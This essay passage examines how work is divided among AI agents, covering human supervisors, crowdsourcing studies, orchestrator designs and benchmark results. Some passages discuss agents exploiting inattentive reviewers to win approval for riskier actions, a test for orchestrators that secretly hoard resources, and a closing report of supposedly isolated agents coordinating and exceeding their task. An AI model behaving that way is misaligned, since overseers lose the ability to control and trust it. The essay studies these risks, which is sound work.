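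This is a good case for people keeping the choice, but it assumes they already have good options to choose from. By the time the planner offers these options, somebody has already traced the infections to the pipes. Earlier in the inquiry, each option would be a way of dividing the work, and the board would find it much harder to tell whether it had been offered good ones. Drexler's argument shows that people can hold authority over a strategy with little effort, but it doesn't show that they can divide the work as easily, and he doesn't claim that it does.

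He predicts that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless someone forces them out, since giving it up would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits. This prediction depends on what a rival could gain by giving up authority first.

### The chief executive who adds nothing

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo expects people to stop being coordinators for reasons of efficiency. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice, or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive.

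Shah disagreed when the two discussed the post. He expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions, at least until problems such as cancer and global poverty had been solved. He compared this to how he used Google Maps, almost always following its directions but checking that it wasn't sending him down a closed road. He thought a company run entirely by AI wouldn't gain much over its competitors, because AI advisers would already be doing most of the thinking in every company. A person would only need to check that the advice made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services.

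Ngo answered that being "in the loop" in this sense hardly matters, because the AI system acts freely unless a person stops it. The system would be like today's chief executives, and people would be like boards of directors. Shah replied that people have a good deal of control over today's chief executives, at least compared with a superintelligent system pursuing a long-term goal.

Shah's reply is reasonable about safety, since a board that can dismiss its chief executive has real power. But directors don't divide up the company's work, so Ngo's comparison seems right about who coordinates. Ngo added that advising a chief executive is about as hard as being one, because nearly all of the job is thinking, including about how to respond to unusual events such as a hurricane hitting a factory. An adviser that could do this would already have the broad judgement that a coordinator needs.

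The map example also makes checking look easier than it often is. A driver can see the barrier across a closed road, but if the hospital's planner leaves out the plumbing, the board just sees a tidy plan with six sensible subtasks. Checking takes little effort when a mistake is visible, as it is in the coding audit, but a missing subtask is usually hard to notice.

How much a company gains by removing people depends on how fast everything else is. If an inquiry takes 90 days of work and the board's decisions add three days of waiting, taking the board out would save at most three of the 93 days.

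| Speed of the work | Days of work | Days waiting for the board | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 90 | 3 | 3% |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 3 | 77% |

Removing the board would save an organisation almost no time in the first row, but in the last row it would let the organisation finish more than four times as fast. Shah's claim that checking is a small burden therefore becomes harder to defend as AI gets faster, at least in work such as programming. The hospital is less affected because a faster coordinator would still have to wait just as long for bacteria to grow.

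A chief executive or a board may also contribute by setting priorities rather than by improving strategy. If the board hasn't yet decided that no cancer patient should wait, the hospital's planner has no such decision to work from, however good its advice. Drexler proposes models that predict what people would approve of, partly so that scarce human attention goes where it is most needed. This helps his case, but it also gives a company another reason to stop asking. If a model were right about the board 99 times in 100, most consultations would look like a waste of time, and the company couldn't tell beforehand which one was needed.

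### Who made the plan in the crowdsourcing studies

Shah and Ngo were arguing about systems that didn't exist yet, but crowdsourcing researchers had already tested who could divide up complex work among many low-paid workers who didn't know one another. In crowdsourcing, a requester posts small paid tasks online for anyone suitable to take. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) points out that people who chain together calls to a language model have much the same problems as these requesters. About 30% of crowd workers' output is low quality, small changes in the instructions affect the answers, and requesters have few ways to interact with the workers. So the crowd studies are a fair guide to coordinating AI workers, though language models contain far more knowledge than a typical crowd worker has, and boredom doesn't affect their work.

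In Turkomatic, a 2012 system by Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, a requester described a job in ordinary language and crowd workers broke it into steps, which other workers carried out or divided further. On their own, the workers managed this only some of the time. The results improved substantially when requesters corrected the plan during the work. A likely reason is that a worker who sees only one branch of a job lacks the context to divide it sensibly, and makes changes that don't fit the rest.

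Crowds can do more of the planning if somebody gives them a procedure. In one experiment with short stories, workers alternated between choosing a high-level goal for the story and breaking that goal into small revisions. Their stories were better than those from a workflow of repeated edits. But researchers had designed the alternation, so the workers were using their judgement within a fixed procedure.

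The opposite approach is for an expert to write the whole plan beforehand. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) studied 22 workers in six online teams that were building web projects using a set workflow. The workflow helped them coordinate, but it often prevented them from changing course when the work required it.

In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017) report that they first tried fixed workflows for open-ended projects, but the teams "kept failing" because nobody could divide the goals completely in advance. They then built Foundry, a system that organises a crowd like a company, with roles, teams and a hierarchy. Any member can copy the current structure, edit its tasks, roles or teams, and submit the changes to the person one level up, who accepts or rejects them. The software merges accepted changes and returns any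 conflicts to the reviewer. It also hires people for new roles from an online marketplace, which took a median of about 14 minutes.

Three leaders from outside the research team each got a budget and six weeks. A medical student wanted an app that let ambulance crews report injuries on the way to hospital. A group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a web portal for planning client workshops. Together they employed 93 crowd workers, who spent 3,261 hours on 639 tasks. All three finished on time, and outside experts judged the products acceptable.

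The plans changed constantly, as the number of accepted and proposed changes to the structures suggests.

| Organisation | Changes submitted | By leaders | By team leads | By other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | 335 | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0% |
| Card game | 113 | 21.2% | 47.8% | 31.0% |
| Workshop portal | 118 | 66.9% | 17.9% | 15.3% |
| All three | 566 | 22.4% | 68.2% | 9.4% |

The paper's text reverses the table's overall shares for leaders and other workers, but the figures for the separate organisations add up to those in the table.

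The medical student made few of the changes himself. He first hired an Android developer and asked her for a plan. Members of the first teams told him they couldn't continue without a back end, the part of the system that stores and serves the data, so he hired three people to build it. When he showed a prototype to local users, he learned that it didn't suit the most severely injured patients, which led to 15 more tasks. He also wondered about American medical privacy law. The marketplace had no expert on it, so he hired a web security engineer in Egypt to study the rules and put him in touch with a university compliance officer.

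Nobody had listed these subtasks at the start. Some came from workers who were stuck, some from users, and one from the leader's worry about the law. A group coordinated the ambulance app. The team leads divided most of the work, and the student supplied the purpose and asked the unexpected questions.

In the card game project, combining the work revealed a task that the original division had left out. The leaders hired 12 poets to write verses for the cards. They then realised that they wanted one tone across all the verses, and hired another poet to turn them into a coherent set.

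In the portal project, the head of the back-end team struggled to make a plan, so the leader put a colleague in charge and kept the former head on as a programmer. This gives some support to Drexler's view that managing a task overlaps only partly with doing it. But the new head came from the same team, so he too knew the technical work.

Valentine and colleagues set out to show that such organisations could work, and had no comparison group. It is therefore unclear whether a fixed plan with a larger budget, or a present-day language model in the leader's place, would have done as well. Some workers also complained that easy changes had replaced careful planning. Still, the results from this study, Turkomatic and the six web teams together suggest that being able to revise the split matters more than who writes the first version. By 2025 Valentine and Bernstein had written a book about such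 temporary expert teams, and Stanford's *How ‘flash teams’ are reshaping global collaboration* (2025) describes these teams as increasingly popular, partly because of AI.

### One engineer and fifty workflows

By 2026, one person could direct AI agents the way the medical student had directed a crowd. In July, Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, his program for running JavaScript, used about 50 agent workflows supervised by one engineer. But porting software is a favourable case because it starts from an existing program, and the hospital has no equivalent. The old program shows what the new one must do, so software can test many of the parts, and the old program's structure suggests how to divide the work.

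The AI companies have published figures about their own research, which is closer to open-ended work. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

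In the same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The label covers work that Claude leads under human supervision.

Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Neither figure shows who divides the tasks. If OpenAI's tasks are well defined when the agent gets them, someone has already done part of the coordinator's job. An "intervention" might mean supplying a password or rejecting the plan. A model that leads a project may have designed it or may only be carrying out most of someone else's design.

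*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a test that would help show whether people are still needed to divide the work. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who only grants approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs. For example, a hospital's coordinating agent would still need people to divide the work if it passed only after somebody had edited its plan, but not if it passed with a person only approving its requests.

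### Ten minutes a question

A person who needs ten minutes for each decision can make 48 in an eight-hour day. If the hospital's inquiry grew to 50 workflows, each raising one question a day, a single supervisor would fall two questions further behind every day and have 180 waiting after 90 days.

If each workflow raises five questions, answering all 250 takes 2,500 minutes, or nearly 42 hours. The supervisor can either answer 48 and leave the rest waiting, or spend less than two minutes on each. To give each question ten minutes, the hospital would need at least six supervisors, who would then have to coordinate with one another.

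Delays build up well before the supervisor reaches the limit. If questions arrive at random moments and each takes s minutes to answer, the average wait before the supervisor turns to a question is

(s/2) × ρ/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the fraction of the working day that the supervisor spends answering. With s = 10, this gives the following:

| Questions a day | Time spent answering | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
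| 24 | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| 36 | 6 hours | 15 minutes |
| 43 | 7 hours 10 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 47 | 7 hours 50 minutes | 3 hours 55 minutes |

A workflow that needs an answer from its supervisor before it can continue is idle until the answer comes. So a manager who wants to keep the agents busy has to either leave the supervisor enough free time to answer quickly, which looks wasteful, or let the agents continue without an answer.

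The flash organisations give a rough idea of how often open-ended work raises such questions. Their members submitted 566 changes in 3,261 hours, about one for every six hours of work. At that rate, fifty workflows running for eight hours would produce about 69 changes a day, enough to occupy a supervisor for eleven and a half hours. Agents may do more work per hour than people, and would then produce more changes. The flash organisations coped because they had 22 team leads, about one for every three other workers. At the same ratio, 50 workflows would need about 15 team leads.

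Software could replace the team leads. Suppose it settles 212 of the 250 daily questions and passes the other 38 to the supervisor, who then has time each day to check ten of the settled questions, chosen at random. If the software makes one serious mistake a day, each mistake has about a 5% chance of being among those ten, and the supervisor will take about 21 days on average to come across one.

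That may be acceptable for purchasing and scheduling. It is less acceptable for an open-ended inquiry, which depends on judging which questions are important, because the software has to make that judgement before anyone looks at them. It could easily mistake a request to test a little-used tap for routine maintenance. The essay on levels of autonomy treats it as an open question how an agent can reliably recognise which actions need approval. Sending the supervisor every question that might matter would avoid the problem, but it would also bring back the queue.

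### When approval stops being coordination

A supervisor with two minutes for each question will probably approve most of what the agents propose. Suppose 80% of proposed plans are sound. A careful reviewer approves 95% of the sound plans and 20% of the flawed ones, so a plan she approves is 95% likely to be sound. A hurried reviewer approves 98% of the sound plans and 90% of the flawed ones, so his approval raises the probability only from 80% to about 81%. He is still formally responsible and may be able to stop the work in an emergency, but his review has almost no effect on how the work is divided.

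The supervisor's approval is part of coordination if she would have rejected a worse plan. The board could test this by occasionally slipping in a plan with a known flaw, such as inspecting every theatre before anyone has checked the figures, and counting how often she sends it back. She also needs a way to get a better plan. If she can only approve or reject one proposal at a time, she can delay a bad division of the work but can't do much to produce a better one.

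Approving a final report can count as coordination too, because judging when the work is complete is part of integration. For example, a supervisor who rejects a report because it leaves 40% of the rise unexplained reopens the inquiry. But a simple program could replace the supervisor if approval only required checking that all six subtasks had come back.

The risk grows if the software has goals that conflict with the user's. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that such an agent could exploit a user's inattention to gradually get approval for riskier actions. Even a harmless agent might learn to write requests that people accept quickly if its developers rewarded it for finishing on time.

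But a person can remain the coordinator without answering every question. The flash organisations had a median of four changes a day each. If other people or software handled the routine requests, a supervisor could spend an hour on each of four proposed changes to the division of the work and have half the day left. She should spend part of that time reading the reports themselves, because nobody will propose adding a subtask that nobody has thought of. She would find the footnote about Monday operations only by reading the reports.

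## Software as coordinator

A supervisor with time for only four careful decisions a day must leave the rest of the coordination to software. Programmers can write out the whole division of work in advance, or write a library of ways to divide tasks for a planning program to combine. A language model can also divide the task if it is prompted or trained to. These designs differ mainly in how much of the dividing people do before the hospital's question arrives.

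### Fixed workflows

A fixed workflow sets the steps, their order and what passes between them. Such a workflow could produce the hospital's annual infection report, since the report has the same chapters every year.

The workers in such a system can be very capable without deciding how the work is divided. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions MetaGPT, in which language models play the product manager, the architect and other members of a software team but follow communication rules that people wrote beforehand.

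A workflow can include branches, such as an instruction to order an audit if the coding rule has changed. Ten yes-or-no branches in a row give 1,024 possible paths, but none leads to the water pipes unless a programmer thought to include that possibility.

A fixed order also makes it easy for each stage to accept the previous stage's output as sound. In a case study from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a pipeline of agents produced a confident probability because later stages didn't check whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. An extra check might have caught this, but somebody would have had to know the workflow needed one.

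### Planners with a library of methods

A hierarchical task network planner, a design from the 1970s, builds its plan from a library of prepared methods. Each method specifies a broad task, the conditions for using the method, and the narrower tasks that replace the broad one. The planner picks a method whose conditions hold, substitutes the narrower tasks, and repeats until a worker can do each remaining task directly. If no method fits a task, the planner goes back to an earlier step and tries a different method.

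A small library for the hospital might look like this:

| Broad task | The method applies when | Narrower tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a rise in infections | The coding rule has changed | Audit the coding, then explain the remainder |
| Explain the remainder | Nobody knows the strains | Identify the strains, then trace their source |
| Trace the source | The strain lives in water | Map the pipes, sample the taps, compare the strains |
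| Trace the source | The strain lives on skin | Observe hand-washing, check the staff rotas |

The coding rule has changed, so the planner begins with the audit, then adds strain identification. It can't yet choose between the last two methods because the laboratory hasn't reported. If it needed a complete plan before anyone started work, it would have to guess or prepare both versions. It does better to expand the task as far as the known facts allow and continue when the results arrive. When the laboratory reports a bacterium that lives in water, the planner sends someone to map the pipes.

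This planner finds the pipes without a language model because the programmer who wrote its library knew about waterborne outbreaks. The programmer had to foresee only the pieces of this inquiry, not the whole. If a task has four subtasks and the library has three methods for each, those twelve methods can be combined into 3⁴ = 81 different plans.

When no method fits, the planner reports that it has no plan. This is useful because the failure is obvious, whereas a language model will nearly always produce some plan, and a bad one may look much like a good one. But the planner can't detect when a method would waste time even though its conditions hold. People must also write the methods and describe the hospital's situation in terms that can be checked against the methods' conditions. A language model could reduce this work by drafting new methods for experts to check and approve.

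### Language models that plan, delegate and merge

A prompted orchestrator needs no library. By 2026 several AI companies offered products built this way. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Code's agent teams and the Agent Swarm of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 as examples. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes in unusual detail how one such system works.

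In that system, a lead agent receives a question, plans how to research it, and saves the plan to a memory file because the software cuts off the agent's working text beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents and gives each a piece of the research. The subagents search at the same time, evaluate what they find, and return condensed results. The lead agent combines these and decides whether more research is needed. If so, it changes its strategy or creates more subagents. When the research is complete, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

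Anthropic chose this design because nobody can predict the steps of open-ended research, so a pipeline that runs once from start to finish can't handle it. On the company's internal test, a lead agent using Claude Opus 4 with subagents using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group of agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

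That question splits almost perfectly into independent parts, since knowing one company's board doesn't help identify another's. Much of the gain may also come from extra computation. A single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the group used about fifteen times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Giving one agent as many tokens as the group would be a fairer comparison, though it might not be able to use them all because they would have to fit into one working text.

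The early versions divided work badly. The lead agent created 50 subagents for simple questions, and subagents distracted one another with updates or kept looking for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent gave a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

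Anthropic's engineers fixed much of this by changing the prompts. The lead agent must now give each subagent an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also has rules for how much effort to spend. A simple fact needs one agent and three to ten searches or other tool calls, a comparison needs two to four subagents, and complex research may need more than ten. The model still divides each task, but with a fair amount of human guidance, which the engineers based on how skilled people do research.

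The advice doesn't solve the problem of coupled tasks. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the system was poorly suited to work with many dependencies, such as most programming. The lead agent had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish, and until then it couldn't redirect them and they couldn't coordinate with each other. In the hospital, a laboratory subagent might find on the first day that a strain survives the disinfectant, but the subagent checking the disinfectant would still finish its original job before receiving that result.

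### Why groups of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined the records of language-model agents working in groups and classified what went wrong. In the first version of the study, as the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it, experts annotated 150 tasks from five open-source systems and found 14 types of failure. A later version covered more than 200 records from seven systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives its breakdown:

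| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | Ignoring the task's instructions, repeating steps, losing the history |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent |
| Verification | 21.30% | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all |

The categories are not equivalent to splitting, communicating and integrating, since an agent that ignores a clear instruction counts as a specification failure even if the task was split well. The mix of failures also varies a lot between systems. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same types to runs of its own agents, repeated steps made up 15.7% and withheld information only 0.8%.

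None of the 14 types covers failing to assign an important question. An annotator can see in the record that two agents did the same search, but the record doesn't show searches that nobody thought of. If agents investigating the hospital's infections never considered water, the record might show six tidy pieces of work and no failure.

Cemri and colleagues found that clearer roles and better orchestration helped too little. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they also argued that better models would not be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. This is plausible for failures such as withheld information, which also occur in groups of clever people. It is less convincing for agents that lose track of a conversation, and models have improved a good deal since 2025.

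*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) classifies failures using only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Agents may ignore one another just as often in discussions that reach a correct answer, in which case this habit would explain little about why the others fail. The classification allows several labels per failure because several causes interact in practice.

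More discussion between agents doesn't always improve the answer. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents criticised each other's estimates until the one with the correct minority view abandoned it, leaving the merging step with no disagreement to reconcile. A coordinator can avoid this by collecting each agent's estimate before the agents see one another's.

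*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared standard ways of organising up to nine agents. Communication grew faster than the number of agents, and coordination became much less efficient beyond a moderate group size. One likely reason is that the number of possible pairs rises from 3 among three agents to 36 among nine. An orchestrator that communicates with each of eight workers separately needs only eight channels, but everything the workers learn from each other then has to pass through it. Kim and colleagues also say that better coordination methods are needed for tasks that require many tools.

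### What an orchestrator hands over

Ruan and colleagues built an orchestrator that does none of the work itself. It has two possible actions, which are to delegate a subtask and to finish with an answer. Each delegation has four fields:

- the instruction, which includes what counts as success
- the context, meaning whatever the worker needs to know from earlier steps
- the tools that the worker may use
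- the model that does the work

For the hospital, the orchestrator might write "find out which taps in the theatres are rarely used", attach the laboratory's finding and the footnote about Mondays, allow access to the maintenance records but not the patient files, and choose a cheap model. The software creates a worker with these settings, and the worker returns a summary, any files it produced, and a list of errors. The orchestrator then writes the next delegation, planning one step at a time so that it never has to commit to a complete division of the task.

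Choosing the context requires judging what is relevant, and the choice seems to affect accuracy. On 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web searches, files and multi-step reasoning, the system got 96% right when the orchestrator selected the context, 86% when workers received only the instruction, and 84% when they received everything. The gaps are only five or six questions, so the exact figures mean little, but it makes sense that both too little and too much context would lower accuracy.

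Ruan and colleagues also compared the system with a single agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. Gemini 3 Flash did all the work in both. The single agent could take up to 500 steps, and the orchestrator could delegate ten times, with up to 50 steps each time.

| Test | Single agent, one try | Single agent, best of three | Orchestrator, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 165 questions | 49% | 66% | 80% |
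| Terminal-Bench, 70 command-line tasks | 29% | 47% | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 software bugs | 64% | 82% | 82% |

The middle column counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. On software bugs, three attempts by one agent did as well as one attempt by the orchestrated system. Running one agent several times is therefore an alternative to orchestration if tests can show which attempt worked. With another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, a simple programming agent scored 84% and the orchestrated system 76%.

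On GAIA, the orchestrator's advantage is harder to explain by extra attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, three attempts would have raised the single agent's score from 49% to about 87%. The score rose only to 66%, so the single agent must have failed some questions repeatedly, and the orchestrator solved at least some of those. But the orchestrator cost $0.79 a question, compared with $0.07 for the single agent, and nobody tested the single agent with eleven attempts, which would have cost about the same.

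Other comparisons favour the single agent. *SAGE* (Strehlow, Küster and colleagues, 2026) gave language models access to 15 service agents with 102 functions for jobs such as managing an office or a warehouse. One model calling functions in a loop scored 4.68 out of 5 on requests that needed one function and 4.20 on requests that needed several. An orchestrator that divided the requests among groups of planners, workers and evaluators scored 4.16 and 3.71, and took at least twice as long. But it used about 18% fewer tokens, because each group received only the functions it needed.

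The models in that study were old by 2026, and most of the requests probably had little to divide. Even when a request needed only one function, and so had no parts, the orchestrator sent it through at least six modules. Strehlow and colleagues expected trouble when the services overlapped or had to interact a lot.

### Training an orchestrator

An orchestrator can learn from examples of good coordination. Ruan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate 2,000 records of a stronger model orchestrating tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash doing the delegated work, the system's score on the GAIA benchmark rose from 57% to 68%. Even before this training, the system did better than Gemini 3 Flash alone, which supports Drexler's claim that coordinating takes less knowledge than doing the work. But the score was 80% when Gemini 3 Flash also coordinated, so the small model was still a considerably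 weaker coordinator.

A model trained to imitate a coordinator can't easily become better than that coordinator. Reinforcement learning might produce a better one, because the model tries many ways of dividing a task and the developers' software makes it more likely to repeat those that led to a correct answer.

*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to teach a model when to divide a task. At each turn, the model can either answer directly or produce a plan and assign each part to a worker. A correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1, with more for using fewer resources, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.1. The model therefore loses much less reward by dividing a simple question than by getting a hard one wrong.

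Liu and colleagues train an orchestrator that plans in stages. It works in a loop:

1. It proposes a milestone, an intermediate aim that someone can check.
2. It plans the subtasks for that milestone, lists which depend on which, and assigns each to a worker.
3. The workers act, in parallel where the dependencies allow.
4. The software combines their results, and the orchestrator either proposes another milestone or answers.

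The hospital's first milestone might be to establish whether the rise is real. The orchestrator would assign the coding audit and the count by theatre, and wait for both results before planning any work on bacteria. If coding explained the whole rise, the orchestrator could answer without planning the rest.

The training has to identify which decisions contributed to a success. The software returns to one milestone or plan in a finished run and replays everything from there with a different choice. Because the history is the same up to that point, a difference in results is better evidence of the choice's effect. The reward depends on both the number of successes and the number of replays. One success in one replay earns 0.83, two in four earn 0.92, and four in four earn 0.996. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary independent runs instead, performance fell by about four percentage points.

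The orchestrator was again a small model, with seven billion parameters. With GPT-5 mini as the worker, the system scored 45.7% on GAIA, while a single GPT-5 mini agent scored 29.1%. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, adding the orchestrator raised a weak worker's score from 31.2% to 70.2%, but GPT-5 mini's only from 87.1% to 95.1%. So better workers can benefit less from a coordinator, at least on tasks they already do well alone.

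In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (October 2026), Wu and Lu point out that an orchestrator makes two decisions: how to split the task and how to run each part. It might give a part to one worker, combine the answers of several, or let them debate. A single reward for the final answer doesn't show which decision caused a wrong result, so it can teach the orchestrator the wrong lesson about splitting.

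Suppose an orchestrator in training tries two ways of splitting the hospital's question, and 1 means that the final answer was right:

| Split | One worker per part | Several workers per part | Debate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By possible cause | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| By department | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Wu and Lu try several ways of running each split. They judge the split by its average result and compare the ways of running it only with one another. Trying each split only once, with one worker per part, would reward the split by department. A separate program chooses the individual workers based on how each did on similar test questions, so the planner can keep working when the workers change.

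They tested this with small models on eight sets of tasks, including these three:

| Tasks | Best single worker | All workers in parallel | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, questions with linked steps | 72.8 | 72.0 | 60.2 | 76.9 |
| TravelPlanner, trips with many constraints | 13.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 17.8 |
| GAIA | 6.1 | 28.5 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Average of all eight | 39.2 | 46.0 | 38.3 | 51.5 |

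Compared with a single worker, the untrained planner did the most harm on tasks whose parts depend on each other. In MuSiQue, a worker needs the answer to one step before it can start the next, and in a travel plan every booking comes out of the same budget. A larger untrained planner did no better, averaging 36.6. So a model may be generally capable but still bad at dividing work, although all these models were far smaller than the best ones of 2026.

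Crediting the two decisions separately brought the largest improvement of any change that Wu and Lu tested, from 49.6 to 51.9. The planner also seems to have learned to limit its splitting. When Wu and Lu kept its splits but gave every part to one worker, it still averaged 50.4 and made only 1.68 calls to workers per task, so it must have left many tasks whole. Some of its advantage over the best single worker comes from choosing a suitable worker for each part.

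All three reinforcement-learning methods run the same task many times and need a way to tell whether the final answer is right. The hospital can't rerun its inquiry from the third week with a different plan, and it has no answer key. An orchestrator trained on questions with known answers may learn habits that also help at the hospital, such as first establishing whether the rise is real. But it was never rewarded for noticing that the question itself was wrong. Liu and colleagues reward plans for being "complete", meaning that they are in the right format and the workers can carry them out, so a plan that met those conditions but omitted the plumbing would get full marks.

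### Two unpublished research papers

Open-ended research is a better test of coordination than questions with answer keys. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They couldn't have learned the answers in training because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

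The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and authors may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. But they also understood the questions better than any outside reviewer would, which is why Kirgis and colleagues preferred their judgment to ordinary peer review.

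The failure could have come from splitting, integrating or judging what mattered. Engineering involves a good deal of splitting and integrating, since the agents had to write programs, run experiments and make the parts work together. They managed this, perhaps because they could tell at once when a program didn't run. Poor judgement about what mattered is therefore the most likely explanation. The agents may have run experiments that worked but didn't bear on the question.

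The result doesn't settle this, however. The agents might have chosen sensible experiments and drawn the wrong conclusion from them, which would be a failure of integration. They might also have started with a reasonable division and kept to it after the early results showed that it was wrong. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving agents part of the authors' work:

| What the agents receive | If they now succeed, the earlier difficulty was |
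|---|---|
| The authors' list of experiments, without results | Deciding what to investigate |
| The authors' results, without conclusions | Producing the right evidence |
| Their own early results, with advice to plan again | Revising the division |

If agents failed even when given all the paper's results, combining them would be at least part of the problem. The hospital's board could run the same test by giving an orchestrator the laboratory's report and the footnote about Mondays, then checking whether its response includes a question about the water.

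### Do these coordinators have goals?

A fixed workflow is rule-following because it would continue with the same steps even if they stopped helping. A planner with a library of methods is also rule-following if it always uses the first one whose conditions are met. The planner is task-directed if it instead predicts the results of alternative plans and picks the best, because a change in what an action achieves would then change the plan.

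Prompted and trained orchestrators are both task-directed. Anthropic's lead agent creates more subagents when it predicts they will fill a gap, and stops when it has enough information. Liu and colleagues' orchestrator chooses each milestone based on the result of the last one. None of the studies shows a coordinator with a standing goal, but none looked for one. These designs also don't give the software anything of its own to lose.

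Reinforcement learning trains a system to achieve results, but the finished model need not pursue the reward, which developers use to adjust the model's parameters. In Cui and colleagues' training, each run ends after at most eight turns and the reward depends on that one task, so an action that helped only with later tasks would receive no reward. As in the overseer argument, this limits what training encourages but does not prove what the model has learned.

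To find out, the hospital could allow its orchestrator 100 calls to workers per inquiry and let it store any it doesn't use. The hospital would tell the orchestrator that the board wants the best possible report now and doesn't want any calls saved. In half the trials, stored calls would carry over to the next inquiry, and in the other half the software would delete them. The hospital would tell the orchestrator which applied.

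| What explains the orchestrator's behaviour | Calls saved if the next inquiry inherits them | Calls saved if the software deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| It cares only about the present job | 0 | 0 |
| It has a habit of saving | 20 | 20 |
| It has a standing goal that the calls would serve | 20 | 0 |

The last pattern would be good evidence of a standing goal, particularly if the orchestrator also concealed what it had saved. Running for too long would not be good evidence of one. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents with agents in commercial use, including runaway loops and endless retries, and a missing stopping rule is enough to cause either.

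A rule can even sacrifice performance on the current task to improve later ones. Wu and Lu's program for choosing workers keeps learning while in use by sometimes trying a worker whose performance is uncertain instead of the one that looks best. The current task may suffer, but later ones benefit, and the average score rose from 51.3 to 52.9 after 15,000 tasks. The program would keep experimenting even if the system were told that the current task was its last, because the formula doesn't include the number of tasks remaining.

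The hospital would have to test the workers together as well as the orchestrator, because agents can coordinate without an appointed orchestrator. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had done so in July and exceeded their task.
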